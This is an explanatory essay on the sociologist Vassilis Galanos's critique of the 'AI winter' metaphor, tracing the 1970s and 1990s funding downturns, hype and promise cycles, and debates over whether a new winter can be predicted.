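# Vassilis Galanos on AI winters and hype cycles

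## Who Galanos is and what the usual story of AI winters says

Vassilis Galanos is a sociologist of technology at the University of Stirling, in Scotland, who studies who makes promises about artificial intelligence, who pays for them, and how people later forget them. Much of this work concerns "AI winters", periods in which funding for AI, and trust in it, fall sharply after unmet promises. Galanos wants people to stop using the metaphor of summers and winters. Galanos (2023) argues in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* that talk of winters wrongly suggests a technology lying dormant, and defended the same position in a 2025 talk with the same title. Galanos accepts that funding and trust fell sharply twice, but the dispute is over what those two episodes were and whether they give anyone a reason to expect a third.

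The argument goes back to Galanos's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. Galanos read documents from two earlier periods of excitement about AI, 1960 to 1975 and 1980 to 1990, and from the quieter years between them. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists between 2017 and 2020, nearly all of them academics. Nineteen belonged to a single collaboration between two universities in the same British city, and sixteen reported strong ties to industry. Galanos invited another 25 people, but one declined and the rest never answered.

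Only three of the interviewees had lived through the first British winter, and seven had experience of the second. So the interviews are good evidence of how researchers in the late 2010s thought about winters, but they offer little evidence of what happened in the 1970s. The account of that period has to rely mainly on documents.

Galanos had two reasons to consult AI researchers. The first was that the people then talking loudest about AI's future mostly did not build it. Britain, the European Union and the United States each published an official report on AI and robotics in October 2016, and Galanos found that the drafters had consulted few AI specialists. The second reason came from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had described a "certainty trough" in which people who produce a piece of knowledge see its weak points, while people who are committed to a technology but slightly removed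 from the work have fewer doubts. If this holds for AI, the doubts of the people who build it are worth recording.

According to the University of Stirling's page *Dr Vassilis Galanos*, Galanos trained first in librarianship and information science, did a doctorate from 2017 to 2022, and is now Lecturer in Digital Work. In 2024 Galanos launched the international research group Critical Hype Studies. Salvaggio (2025), in *Future Fatigue*, lists Galanos among the people setting an agenda for "hype studies" through a conference in Barcelona that September.

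### The usual story

The field got its name from a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence". They proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Larger sums followed. In 1963 the US defence research agency now known as DARPA funded a big computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and AI centres opened at Carnegie Mellon and Edinburgh.

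A 1966 American report found that machine translation had failed, and some authors date an early winter from then. In 1973 the physicist James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised. Most accounts place the first winter proper in the years that followed.

The revival came around 1980, with trade shows, a new professional association and a wave of "expert systems", programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. In 1982 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing programme, Britain with Alvey, and the European Economic Community with ESPRIT. By the early 1990s enthusiasm had collapsed again.

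Sources differ on when the collapse happened. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, gives 1987 for the crash of the market in Lisp machines (computers built to run the programming language that most AI researchers used), 1988 for the halt to new AI spending under Strategic Computing, and 1993 for the low point of expert systems. Galanos puts the second winter in the early 1990s. The dates probably differ because they mark different events. A hardware market can crash years before governments wind up their programmes.

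Even Galanos's own dates vary a little. In the thesis, Galanos dates the winters that British interviewees remembered to roughly 1973 to 1980 and 1992 to 2005, but the later paper starts them in 1973 and 1991. All of these years are best treated as approximate.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "AI winter" was already in use by 1984. That year the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records what the speakers said. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing had failed, the Japanese government had withdrawn from computing, every start-up had gone under, and funding for the whole field had ended. Researchers would then rush to rename their projects. McDermott reported that some people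 called this condition the "AI Winter".

The joke depends on knowing that a nuclear winter is the cold and dark that would follow a nuclear war, and Galanos also reads the phrase as an allusion to this. It is an odd source for a theory of seasons, because a nuclear winter is a catastrophe, and McDermott did not describe a spring afterward or winters that return on a schedule. McDermott did not think an AI winter was likely, and raised the possibility so that researchers would discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

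The episode has changed somewhat in the retelling. *AI winter* credits the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading AI researchers, and describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders cut back, and serious research ends. But Minsky was not among the panellists whom McDermott introduced. Schank was, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people whose AI background was, in many cases, having read a book on it. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to then complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

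The phrase may also be older than the panel. Nerlich (2025), in *AI winter and AI bubble*, dates talk of an AI winter to the 1970s. McDermott's remark that "some" people used the phrase shows at least that it was not new in 1984.

### How a promise becomes a debt

Schank also told the Austin audience that AI had promised so much that it was now obliged to produce working systems. A similar idea is central to Galanos's field, the sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about the future shape what people fund, build and regulate now. Harro van Lente, whom Galanos draws on, writes of "promise-requirement cycles". The only reliable way to find out whether a promise is sound is to try to keep it, so once people take a promise seriously, someone has to fund the work and start it.

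In an invented example, a laboratory tells a research council that in five years its program will translate Russian physics papers with no human help, and the council awards it a grant. A rival laboratory has been building a more modest tool that helps human translators look up technical terms. That project looks timid at the next funding round, so the rival promises full translation too, perhaps in four years. The council now has several such applications and makes full translation the goal of its programme. Five years later, an assessor measures every laboratory against that goal. The look-up tool may work, and translators may use it every day, but the assessor still reports a failure because no laboratory has produced the full translation they all promised.

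Nobody in this example has to lie, since each party responds sensibly to the previous party's move. Galanos borrows the term "enactors" for those who develop a technology and talk up its prospects, and "selectors" for those, such as research councils, who judge the competing promises and choose among them. Governments can play these roles as well as laboratories. The obvious real case is the 1980s programmes, in which the United States, Britain and the European Community each increased its commitment after Japan had done so.

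The specialists Galanos interviewed said that hype could hurt their research, because people come to expect or fear more than a laboratory can deliver. Yet many of them admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. This evidence is self-reported and comes from a small, mostly academic group, but the admission is easier to believe because it goes against the specialists' own interests.

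### Hype, the hype cycle and the AI effect

In this literature, hype is shared, exaggerated talk about what a technology will do, and it attracts money, attention and policy. One researcher's exaggerated claim is not hype unless others share it. Hype includes fears as well as hopes.

Galanos gives an example of this sharing. Roboticists at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, to help customers in a local supermarket. It couldn't cope with the background noise, hardly moved, and unsettled some shoppers. After a week the owners asked the university to take it away. The roboticists considered this a useful trial. On 21 January 2018 a Scottish newspaper ran a balanced report. The next day, within hours, other outlets were reporting that the robot had been "fired" and "sacked" for scaring customers, and by the end of the month the story had reached a pan-African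 news channel. No single reporter had to invent much. The manufacturer complained to the researchers about the publicity. Galanos and the roboticists thought the story spread because the public was already hearing about robots as beings that might hold jobs and rights. Three months earlier, a robot named Sophia had received citizenship in a publicity event.

The hype cycle is the idea that a technology passes from inflated expectations through disappointment to a realistic view of its uses. An AI winter is the period of disappointment. AI fits this pattern awkwardly because the excitement returns instead of settling down. Galanos compared a popular book about intelligent robots from the 1950s with one about AI from 2019 and found the themes astonishingly alike, but refuses to conclude from this that history moves in cycles.

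AI's record looks like a string of failures partly because of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling something AI once it works. The best-known statement of it is in a 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who attributed the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said his original remark had been about intelligence, not AI. Galanos calls the AI effect a "folk theory", which seems fair, since practitioners repeat it but nobody has measured how often it holds. Still, people in the field recognise it. Schank told the Austin panel that the more his company learned about making products, the less those products looked like AI.

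The AI effect is easy to confuse with relabelling, which means continuing a line of research under a name other than AI. McDermott's researchers are relabelling when they hurriedly rename their own projects because the old name no longer brings in money. In the AI effect, other people stop calling the work AI after it has succeeded. Anyone who counts only work labelled "AI" will undercount the research in both cases.

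### Why hype can help as well as harm

This bears on Galanos's most distinctive claim about hype, that it can do a field good. The familiar harm is that promised results don't arrive on time, and funders stop trusting the people who promised them. But hype also brings in people, money and favourable rules that a modest forecast would not have attracted, and sometimes the promised result arrives years after assessors have judged the work a failure. Galanos calls this the "something came out of it" effect, and historians can see it only if they follow the work past that early judgment. Strategic Computing, which missed its main goal but produced components that other people went on using, is the kind of case Galanos has in mind.

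Other writers judge hype more harshly than Galanos does. Gemma Milne, whose 2020 book he discusses at some length, also sees hype as double-edged, but contrasts it with facts and rational thinking. Galanos objects that the two can't be separated so cleanly, because hype influences what people consider reasonable. In the translation example, people came to see full automatic translation as the sensible goal only after enough laboratories had promised it.

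Useful results do not by themselves show that hype is beneficial in the long run, because almost any large research programme produces some, and the same money spent with less exaggeration might have produced just as much. A late success also does not prove an early sceptical assessment wrong. If a laboratory promises translation in five years and delivers it in forty, it was right that translation was possible, but its forecast was still wrong and still harmed the people who had planned around it.

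## How Galanos reads the two downturns

Machine translation lost its funding some years before the rest of AI did. During the Cold War, American agencies wanted to read Russian documents in bulk, and some scientists expected computers to translate them easily. In 1947 the mathematician Warren Weaver wrote that an article in Russian was really an English one "coded in some strange symbols", which a machine would only have to decode. In 1966 a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported on progress. According to Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored the panel, and American funding for machine translation dried up after its damning verdict.

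Galanos doubts that this was a winter for AI as a whole. ALPAC dealt with one application, and interest in the wider field was still growing. Three years later, the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence drew more than 600 people and sponsorship from 16 technical societies.

In 1969 the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited defence research money to projects "with a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". AI researchers had been used to far more freedom. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, recalled that in the 1960s his group told the defence research agency only in general terms what it would do with a grant, and then did what it thought right. Larry Roberts, who managed programmes at the agency, said that after the amendment, staff stressed the possible impact of AI in their submissions to Congress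 and played down the theory.

Haigh dates the explicit restriction on the agency to 1973 and traces it to worries during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. Whichever date is right, the rule applied to defence research in general, so it is weak evidence that Congress had lost faith in AI.

### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council, a major public funder of university science, asked James Lighthill to survey AI. Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician who worked on fluids. He finished the survey in 1972, and the council published it in 1973. Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people in a specific industrial, military or scientific task. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, which served neurobiology and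 psychology. Category B was "bridge activity", mainly building robots, which was meant to link the other two. Lighthill supported A and C. He thought B could be justified only by what it contributed to them, and found that it had contributed little.

His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step. There are then a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster would let the robot plan only three steps further ahead. Methods that worked in a small demonstration could therefore fail as soon as the problem grew.

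Lighthill's division between good and bad work was less neat than his categories suggest. Agar (2020) notes in *What is science for?*, an archival study of the report, that Lighthill also saw failures in category A, where programs for proving mathematical theorems had disappointed. He highly praised one piece of category B work, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which followed typed English instructions about blocks on a simulated table. But he cautioned against generalizing from it, adding that "One swallow does not make a summer".

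The BBC televised a debate on the report in 1973. John McCarthy later recalled telling Lighthill that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own field included turbulence, replied that it was time to give up on it. The BBC left this exchange out of the broadcast, which McCarthy regretted because it could have shown viewers how readily Lighthill would give up on a science. This is an opponent's recollection, but it suggests that Lighthill was not holding AI to a special standard.

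### Who defined AI, and by what test

It interests Galanos that an outsider defined AI. The field's founders had described it many times, but the earliest text Galanos could find that set out to define it was by Lighthill, a critic. Galanos suspects that Lighthill used the alphabetical scheme to make his criticism look rigorous. The scheme also put robots back into AI, although McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from the study of automata.

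This claim depends on a strict idea of what counts as a definition. In 1968 Marvin Minsky called AI the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Many later writers quote this as a definition, but Galanos doesn't count it, because Minsky wrote it as a passing description in a preface. Agar's research complicates the claim further. Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh, had sent the same council a report in the mid-1960s that drew the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, computer-based study of the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his scheme on Michie's drawing, directly or indirectly, which would mean that the outsider's definition of AI relied on an insider's work.

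ALPAC, the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill all held a young science to a standard of short-term practical use. Galanos argues that, under this pressure, people came to see AI less as a science of intelligence and more as a technology that ought to deliver products. This broader argument does not depend on Lighthill having been first. Galanos leaves open whether the Mansfield Amendment influenced Lighthill, directly or indirectly.

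Agar's account does not require such an influence. Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He once delayed a pioneering paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for aero-engine designers. So he would probably have asked what robots were for even without the example of Congress.

### The quarrel at Edinburgh

Agar also found that the Science Research Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report appeared independent. The council had reason to worry about Edinburgh, then the leading British centre for AI. Michie had persuaded Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him there from Cambridge. He wanted principles for building intelligent robots, while they wanted computer models that would explain how people think. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*,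 describes serious disagreements from the start. Gregory left in 1970, and the university reorganised the department under a steering committee, but the tensions continued. Howe, who had taken over Gregory's group, writes that the council learned of the discord and reacted by inviting Lighthill to review the field.

Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. This claim is stronger than Agar's own summary, because a funder can steer a reviewer without having already decided the outcome. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the council's concerns about cost.

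The council printed the survey with comments from other scientists, which show how divided Edinburgh was. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes replies from both Michie and Longuet-Higgins. Michie attacked the survey, while Longuet-Higgins objected only that Lighthill gave too much weight to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty, and had consulted too few experts. This complaint is only partly fair, since Lighthill spent thirty-nine full days on the work and his report lists about fifty people, including McCarthy, Minsky and Michie himself.

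*A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, which Galanos later wrote with Williams and Yang, relies heavily on Howe but leaves out the quarrel. It records the quarrel's results: a single Department of Artificial Intelligence from 1974, a separate unit for Michie, and only four academic staff in the department by 1979. In the thesis, Galanos stresses the discord and argues that funders treated the researchers' conduct as a sign of whether the technology deserved support. If this is right, the best-known cause of the first winter was partly a dispute among a few colleagues in one city, which gives little reason to expect the same thing to happen again at regular intervals.

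### A winter only in funding

Galanos concludes that the late 1970s were a winter "only in terms of AI funding", and mainly in Britain. Research continued, often under other names. The US defence agency funded a programme on speech understanding from 1971 to 1976. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum's group developed the early expert systems DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from their formulas and laboratory measurements, and then MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. In Edinburgh's much-reduced department, David Warren developed a version of the programming language Prolog that, according to Howe, strongly influenced Japan's big computing project of the 1980s.

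Meanwhile, people outside the field kept writing about AI. In 1978 the art curator Jasia Reichardt published a popular book on robots, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman published one on what computers meant for philosophy. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book won a Pulitzer Prize.

Some of this evidence is better than the rest. DENDRAL's first results date from 1968, so the project shows that work survived the downturn but not that the downturn produced it. The speech programme also supports the opposing view, because conventional histories list the agency's frustration with it as a cause of the winter. The books show that the public liked the idea of AI, but they are little evidence of whether researchers could get grants.

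Haigh has stronger evidence and draws a stronger conclusion, that there was no first AI winter. He found that the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American computer scientists' society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM itself grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. He suggests that the idea of a winter comes from a few elite laboratories that had depended on generous defence contracts, because their researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

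The two accounts are closer than Haigh's title suggests. Haigh counts people and words, which don't measure funding, so funding could still have fallen. The counts also provide little evidence about Britain, where Edinburgh certainly shrank. But they are somewhat at odds with Galanos's claim about relabelling. Thousands of people were joining a group with "artificial intelligence" in its name while, according to Galanos, researchers were presenting their work as something else. Perhaps researchers avoided the term in grant applications but still used it among themselves.

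### Japan's project and the responses to it

Japan's trade ministry promised that the Fifth Generation project, which ran until 1993, would produce computers that could draw inferences from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Americans took the announcement seriously because Japanese firms already dominated the markets for cars and stereos.

Feigenbaum did more than anyone to spread the alarm. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about the Japanese plan that, by McCorduck's count, sold about half a million copies. They thought Japan was unlikely to succeed completely within ten years, but warned that even partial success could let it dominate the market. Feigenbaum gave Congress the same warning in almost the same words, and proposed a national response. Some researchers complained that the book's real purpose was to enlarge his research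 budget. He also had commercial interests. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) that Feigenbaum co-founded three companies.

The American response, Strategic Computing, cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Robert Cooper, one of its two leaders, did not share the alarm about Japan. He thought the Japanese project focused too much on the Japanese language to do to American computing what Japan had done to other industries. But he saw that he could use the project politically to get new money. This supports Galanos's view of hype as something people use, since Cooper could benefit from the fear of Japan without sharing it.

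The other leader, Robert Kahn, planned the programme as a pyramid. Military applications would determine what intelligent functions the machines needed, those functions would determine the design of the computers, and the designs would determine the chips and networks underneath. According to an earlier version of the plan, success would depend on technological breakthroughs. That was a serious weakness, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough, and the managers of the military applications could not know when the technology would be ready.

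Galanos writes that the programme promised a general-purpose, human-level AI system. Haigh describes a more limited promise, that existing techniques for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale military use once computers were faster, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. By Haigh's account, the programme failed to meet a much easier goal than the one Galanos describes.

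Britain's Alvey programme brought government, universities and companies together from 1983, and promised less. Its documents mostly avoided the term "AI" and used "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems" instead. Lighthill, when asked for advice, approved of the plans because they had direct links to industry. Alvey's director, Brian Oakley, called the Lighthill report "paradise lost" for British AI and the Alvey report "paradise regained". Howe reports that Alvey money helped Edinburgh's AI department grow from four academic staff to fifteen, and that one project, a design tool for mechanical engineers, was later used to design drugs.

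Galanos argues that Alvey and its European counterpart ESPRIT escaped a reputation for failure partly because they had not promised AI. This is plausible and fits the view that assessors measure a project against its promises. But Alvey's record is less clear than its reputation suggests. Confidential sources told Galanos that a key figure had covered up its failure by writing a favourable assessment, an allegation outsiders cannot check. Sloman also criticised the programme on the record for buying unsuitable computers because they were British.

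### Why the parts did not fit together

The problems with expert systems began with how people built them. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down what the specialist knew as rules, tested the rules on cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake. A system for diagnosing infections was useless for finding oil, so engineers had to start again for each new subject.

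Kahn's solution was the "empty shell". Feigenbaum's group had already made one by removing the medical rules from MYCIN, which left a program that could reason from any rules put into it. Kahn promised a general shell that the military could quickly adapt to any task, and the agency gave a company called Teknowledge almost $2 million to develop one. To work at military scale, the systems needed far more rules, computers had to run them much faster, and adding knowledge had to become easier. The systems also had to work with the programme's other parts. A self-driving vehicle, for example, can't apply a rule about avoiding ditches if its vision program fails to recognise a ditch.

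Progress was too uneven for this. Speech recognition did well, but computer vision fell short of the agency's expectations, and nobody produced the general expert system. The agency abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh adds that budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the retreat. Japan's project also failed to combine its components, though McCorduck credits it with training a generation of young scientists.

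Companies had a different problem, the cost of maintaining expert systems. The computer maker DEC had a celebrated one, XCON, that worked out which parts a customer's order required. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies also had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to replace experts, and most couldn't afford a staff that size.

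### From "machine intelligence" to "software"

In 1989 Strategic Computing's planners drafted a successor, SC2, to run from 1990 to 1995. It kept the basic goals and gave computer networks a larger role, but "software" replaced "machine intelligence" in the pyramid of goals. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the programme's history, saw this small change of wording as a sign of a profound change in how the agency and many computer scientists thought about AI. SC2 never went ahead, and the agency turned many of the component projects into separate practical ones without formally explaining this to Congress.

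Galanos sees this as a clear case of AI continuing under another name. Roland and Shiman's own conclusion is more mixed. They judge that AI fell into another winter at what they call the coarse-grained level, because the programme didn't build the integrated intelligent system it had promised. At the fine-grained level, they looked at what became of the individual pieces and found AI throughout modern life, in cars, consumer electronics and medical devices. Carnegie Mellon's work on self-driving vehicles, partly funded by the programme, also provided a foundation for later ones.

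But relabelling can explain only part of what happened. Haigh quotes Roland and Shiman's finding that the agency redirected its computer research toward high-performance computing, which aimed for fast numerical calculation rather than logical reasoning. Researchers in symbolic AI, the approach based on explicit rules, had therefore lost a funder as well as the name for their work.

Galanos gives two more reasons to doubt that the second winter was severe. The US Commerce Department estimated that the world market for AI systems was worth about $900 million in 1993, and the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, appeared in 1995. Neither is decisive, because one year's sales can't show whether a market has shrunk, and universities may go on teaching a subject after investors have left it. Haigh notes that AI became a core part of the recommended American computer science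 curriculum around 1990, just as the boom was ending.

Haigh rejects the first winter but has no doubt about the second, which he thinks lasted two decades. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in English-language books as at its peak. But this measure would also fall if researchers stopped using the phrase, and Haigh himself says that work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning". He also points out that in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

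The collapse of the expert-system companies is harder to explain away. Haigh compares them with the companies that sold relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both technologies came out of research laboratories at around the same time, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. The market for expert-system software collapsed because most customers could not keep the systems running.

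## Whether AI winters can be used to predict

Galanos thinks that past AI winters cannot be used to predict when the next one will come. People who know AI's history often treat its two downturns as a pattern. At conferences, Galanos kept meeting optimists who said that this time the field would deliver and sceptics who said that history was repeating itself. Both groups assume that AI must either break a cycle or follow it, an assumption Galanos rejects.

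### Why two winters do not make a season

Galanos's argument starts from the view that AI is a bundle of techniques and applications, such as speech recognition, recommendation systems and robotic vehicles, rather than a single technology. *Does AI Even Exist?* (2025) puts this more provocatively, claiming that "AI does not exist". Researchers keep developing parts of the bundle when funding and trust fall. Galanos points out in the thesis that there would otherwise have been no revival in the 2010s.

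The metaphor also implies that AI winters recur in a cycle, which the history does not support. Seasons return because the Earth orbits the sun, and nothing comparable drives research budgets. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2020), in *AI and Its New Winter*, made a similar complaint: "The trouble with seasonal metaphors is that they are cyclical." Anyone who says that AI survived one winter must then expect another. Galanos dates the start of the two winters to 1973 and 1991, eighteen years apart. If they recurred at that interval, a third would have begun in 2009, just before neural networks took off. Two winters give only one interval, which is not enough to establish a cycle.

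AI has also changed from one hype cycle to the next. Galanos suggests that judging today's field by its early failures may be like judging chemistry by the failures of alchemy. The comparison is a little generous to AI, because researchers still have to promise results to funders, even if their techniques are new.

Galanos adds that asking when the next winter will come has "self-fulfilling undertones". For example, a research council that expects a collapse could cause one by cutting its grants early and leading other funders to do the same. This is a reason to be careful with forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a self-fulfilling forecast comes true. A warning can also help prevent a collapse, as McDermott hoped in 1984.

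Galanos argues that hype moves between social groups instead of fading, either because researchers rename their techniques or because people outside the field take up the subject. Galanos partly agrees with a writer who compared AI hype to a virus that keeps finding new hosts: first research laboratories, then the defence industry and Hollywood, and lately businesses and the general public. This is a useful correction to the hype cycle, but it matters a great deal which group is excited, because enthusiasm among film-makers doesn't replace a laboratory's lost grant.

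The other claim is that fear of a winter is "a necessary component of the hype itself". Warnings of collapse keep AI in the news and suggest that a lot is at stake. But "necessary" is too strong, because researchers made extravagant promises in the 1950s and 1960s, before anyone is known to have talked about AI winters.

### Neural networks through both winters

Neural networks are a good test of whether techniques survive an AI winter. They learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Most AI researchers once thought neural networks were a dead end, but the leading AI systems are now based on them.

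Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1972, the year Lighthill finished his report. Galanos recounts that Hinton received the degree in the aftermath of the report and could not find a job. He later found a place at Carnegie Mellon, then moved to Canada, partly because American research money came from the defence agency.

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. The network makes a prediction, and the program measures the error. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed, and adjusts each one slightly. After many repetitions the predictions improve. Galanos notes that the paper never used the term "artificial intelligence". Neural network researchers had their own conferences and journals, and many considered their field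 a separate science. The US defence agency also treated the two fields as separate. Strategic Computing had left out neural networks, but in 1988 the leader of an agency study described AI as an already mature technology and neural networks as the next major advance.

The next step was ImageNet, a collection of pictures that Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton introduced in 2009 and that grew to more than 14 million. The group took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s, found the pictures through web searches, and paid online workers to label them. In its paper, the group wrote of the "explosion of image data on the Internet" and, according to Galanos, avoided mentioning AI.

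From 2010 the group ran a competition to recognise these pictures. A program could suggest five labels for each picture, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2019 newspapers were calling Hinton one of the "godfathers of AI".

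Anyone who judged the prospects of neural networks in 1990 by the market for expert systems would have been badly wrong. This supports the claim that a fall in funding for "AI" is weak evidence of how a particular technique will develop.

The term "neural networks" is weaker evidence of relabelling. In a talk transcribed by the website Archives of IT, Galanos said that Hinton "essentially rebranded" his work as neural networks. But Galanos also traced the idea to the 1940s and attributed the avoidance of the AI label to a long dispute with researchers in symbolic AI, so those who avoided the label were not simply hiding from funders.

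The example also doesn't show that the winters did no harm. Twenty-six years passed between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet, and nobody knows how much of that time better funding would have saved. The progress wasn't entirely gradual either. One specialist told Galanos that people like him had spent years working out how few layers a network needed. Then deep learning arrived, and researchers used as many layers and as much data as they needed. An observer could not have predicted the timing of that jump from the years of small improvements.

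### Grudin's alternating seasons

In *AI and HCI*, Jonathan Grudin (2009) adds a cause to the seasonal picture. Grudin had worked in several AI groups as a specialist in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, and wondered why the two fields stayed apart. AI researchers had ambitious long-term goals and needed expensive machines, while HCI researchers made quicker improvements to computers that many people already used. Because the fields competed for resources, HCI flourished during AI winters and moved more slowly when AI was in favour.

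Galanos objects that this model overlooks gradual work in both fields, and that much of the apparent switching may be a change in vocabulary. The same work can count as either AI or HCI. For example, people soon began to use ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is hard to say whether it is an AI system or a new way of using the internet.

The point about vocabulary is fair, but it does not refute Grudin, because two fields can overlap and still compete for the same grants. An example from Galanos's talk fits Grudin's model. During the pandemic everything was about virtual reality, and afterwards attention returned to AI. Unlike a metaphor, a model that includes a cause can be used to predict when a pattern should stop, and Grudin did not expect the alternation to go on forever. By 2009 he saw the fields converging, partly because AI could by then run on widely used computers.

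Galanos coined two words for this history. "Hypernetics", which became "hybernetics" in Galanos's 2025 abstract, is the view that many intertwined stories drive the history of technology and feed back into one another. "Eggspoontations" refers to the experience of very fast and very slow change at once, like an egg-and-spoon race in which the runners creep forward while huge screens around them flash pictures of the future. The image describes Hinton's career well, but neither word adds much to the argument, because van Lente's promise-requirement cycles already include the feedback and neither word helps anyone decide what to measure.

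### What the specialists said

For the chapter on promises, Galanos used 14 of the 25 interviews, mostly with people who had at least twenty years' experience, and gave the interviewees comic pseudonyms. Their answers show a range of informed opinion, but not how common each view is.

They disagreed about whether winters had happened. "Matt McMeister" took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s, in the middle of the second winter, and didn't notice one. "Evan Replicautious" said his winter came in 2007 and 2008, when he and his colleagues struggled to interest rich European families and Californian fund managers in an investment fund run by AI. Ten years later, he said, anyone with AI in a business plan seemed able to get money. "Douglas Medicliff", who used neural networks to study Parkinson's disease, counted at least three peaks of hype, each followed by "the doldrums".

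"Isaac Cognispatious", who was at Edinburgh when Lighthill was preparing his report, thought people exaggerated its effect. The problems had turned out harder than researchers had promised, and rival groups had fought over funds, so there was "a winter of nobody winning for a short time".

Galanos concludes that perceptions of a winter depend on where people were. That is true, but some of these accounts are better evidence than others. McMeister admitted that as a student he would not have known about a difficult year for funding. "Connie Converse" could choose the title of the master's degree she finished in 2000. She picked informatics because artificial intelligence "sounded so old fashioned", which is direct evidence that the name had lost its appeal.

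Opinions about a new winter were just as divided. "Edmond Intelligendson" saw a danger of one because people in many industries were "almost betting" on AI to solve their problems. If it failed, they might turn to quantum computing or nuclear fusion. Converse thought that limits on the use of private data could cause a winter. "Aaron Auticous" expected disappointment over driverless cars to cause a slowdown, "but not a sharp cold winter". "Ravi Autonomaskar", who worked on autonomous vehicles, did not know whether a winter would come. He thought people might find the tools useful enough to ignore the broken promises, which is closest to what has happened so far.

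Galanos's own position changed over these years. In November 2019, Galanos's talk *How to Survive a New AI Winter* offered an Edinburgh audience lessons from AI's history and a screening of the Lighthill debate. The title alone is weak evidence of what Galanos believed, but Galanos also writes that the possibility of a new winter guided much of the thesis. By 2023, Galanos was suggesting that talk of a new winter "may be more of a rhetorical device than a reflection of technological stagnation".

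### What the argument does not rule out

It is possible to forecast an AI winter without believing that winters recur in cycles. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald (2023) defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. Grunewald thought that the earlier winters had happened mainly because AI failed to produce impressive results, and that current systems were already impressive and more widely used.

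Galanos's premises don't rule out such a forecast. Researchers can keep improving their techniques while investment halves. Someone can also deny that a winter must return and still put the chance of one at 5% or 50%.

Oddly, though, investment could remain high during a winter under this definition. Jason Whittaker's *What the AI bubble means in 2026* (2026) puts American technology companies' investment in AI at more than $350 billion in 2025, up from $104 billion in 2024. If that sum halved, the companies would still be investing about $175 billion, well above the 2024 figure, yet a similar fall worldwide would count as a winter. In a comment on *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald conceded that the definition was "pretty inclusive (maybe too much so)". Such an inclusive definition helps Galanos's case, because even a correct forecast of investment might reveal little about the technology.

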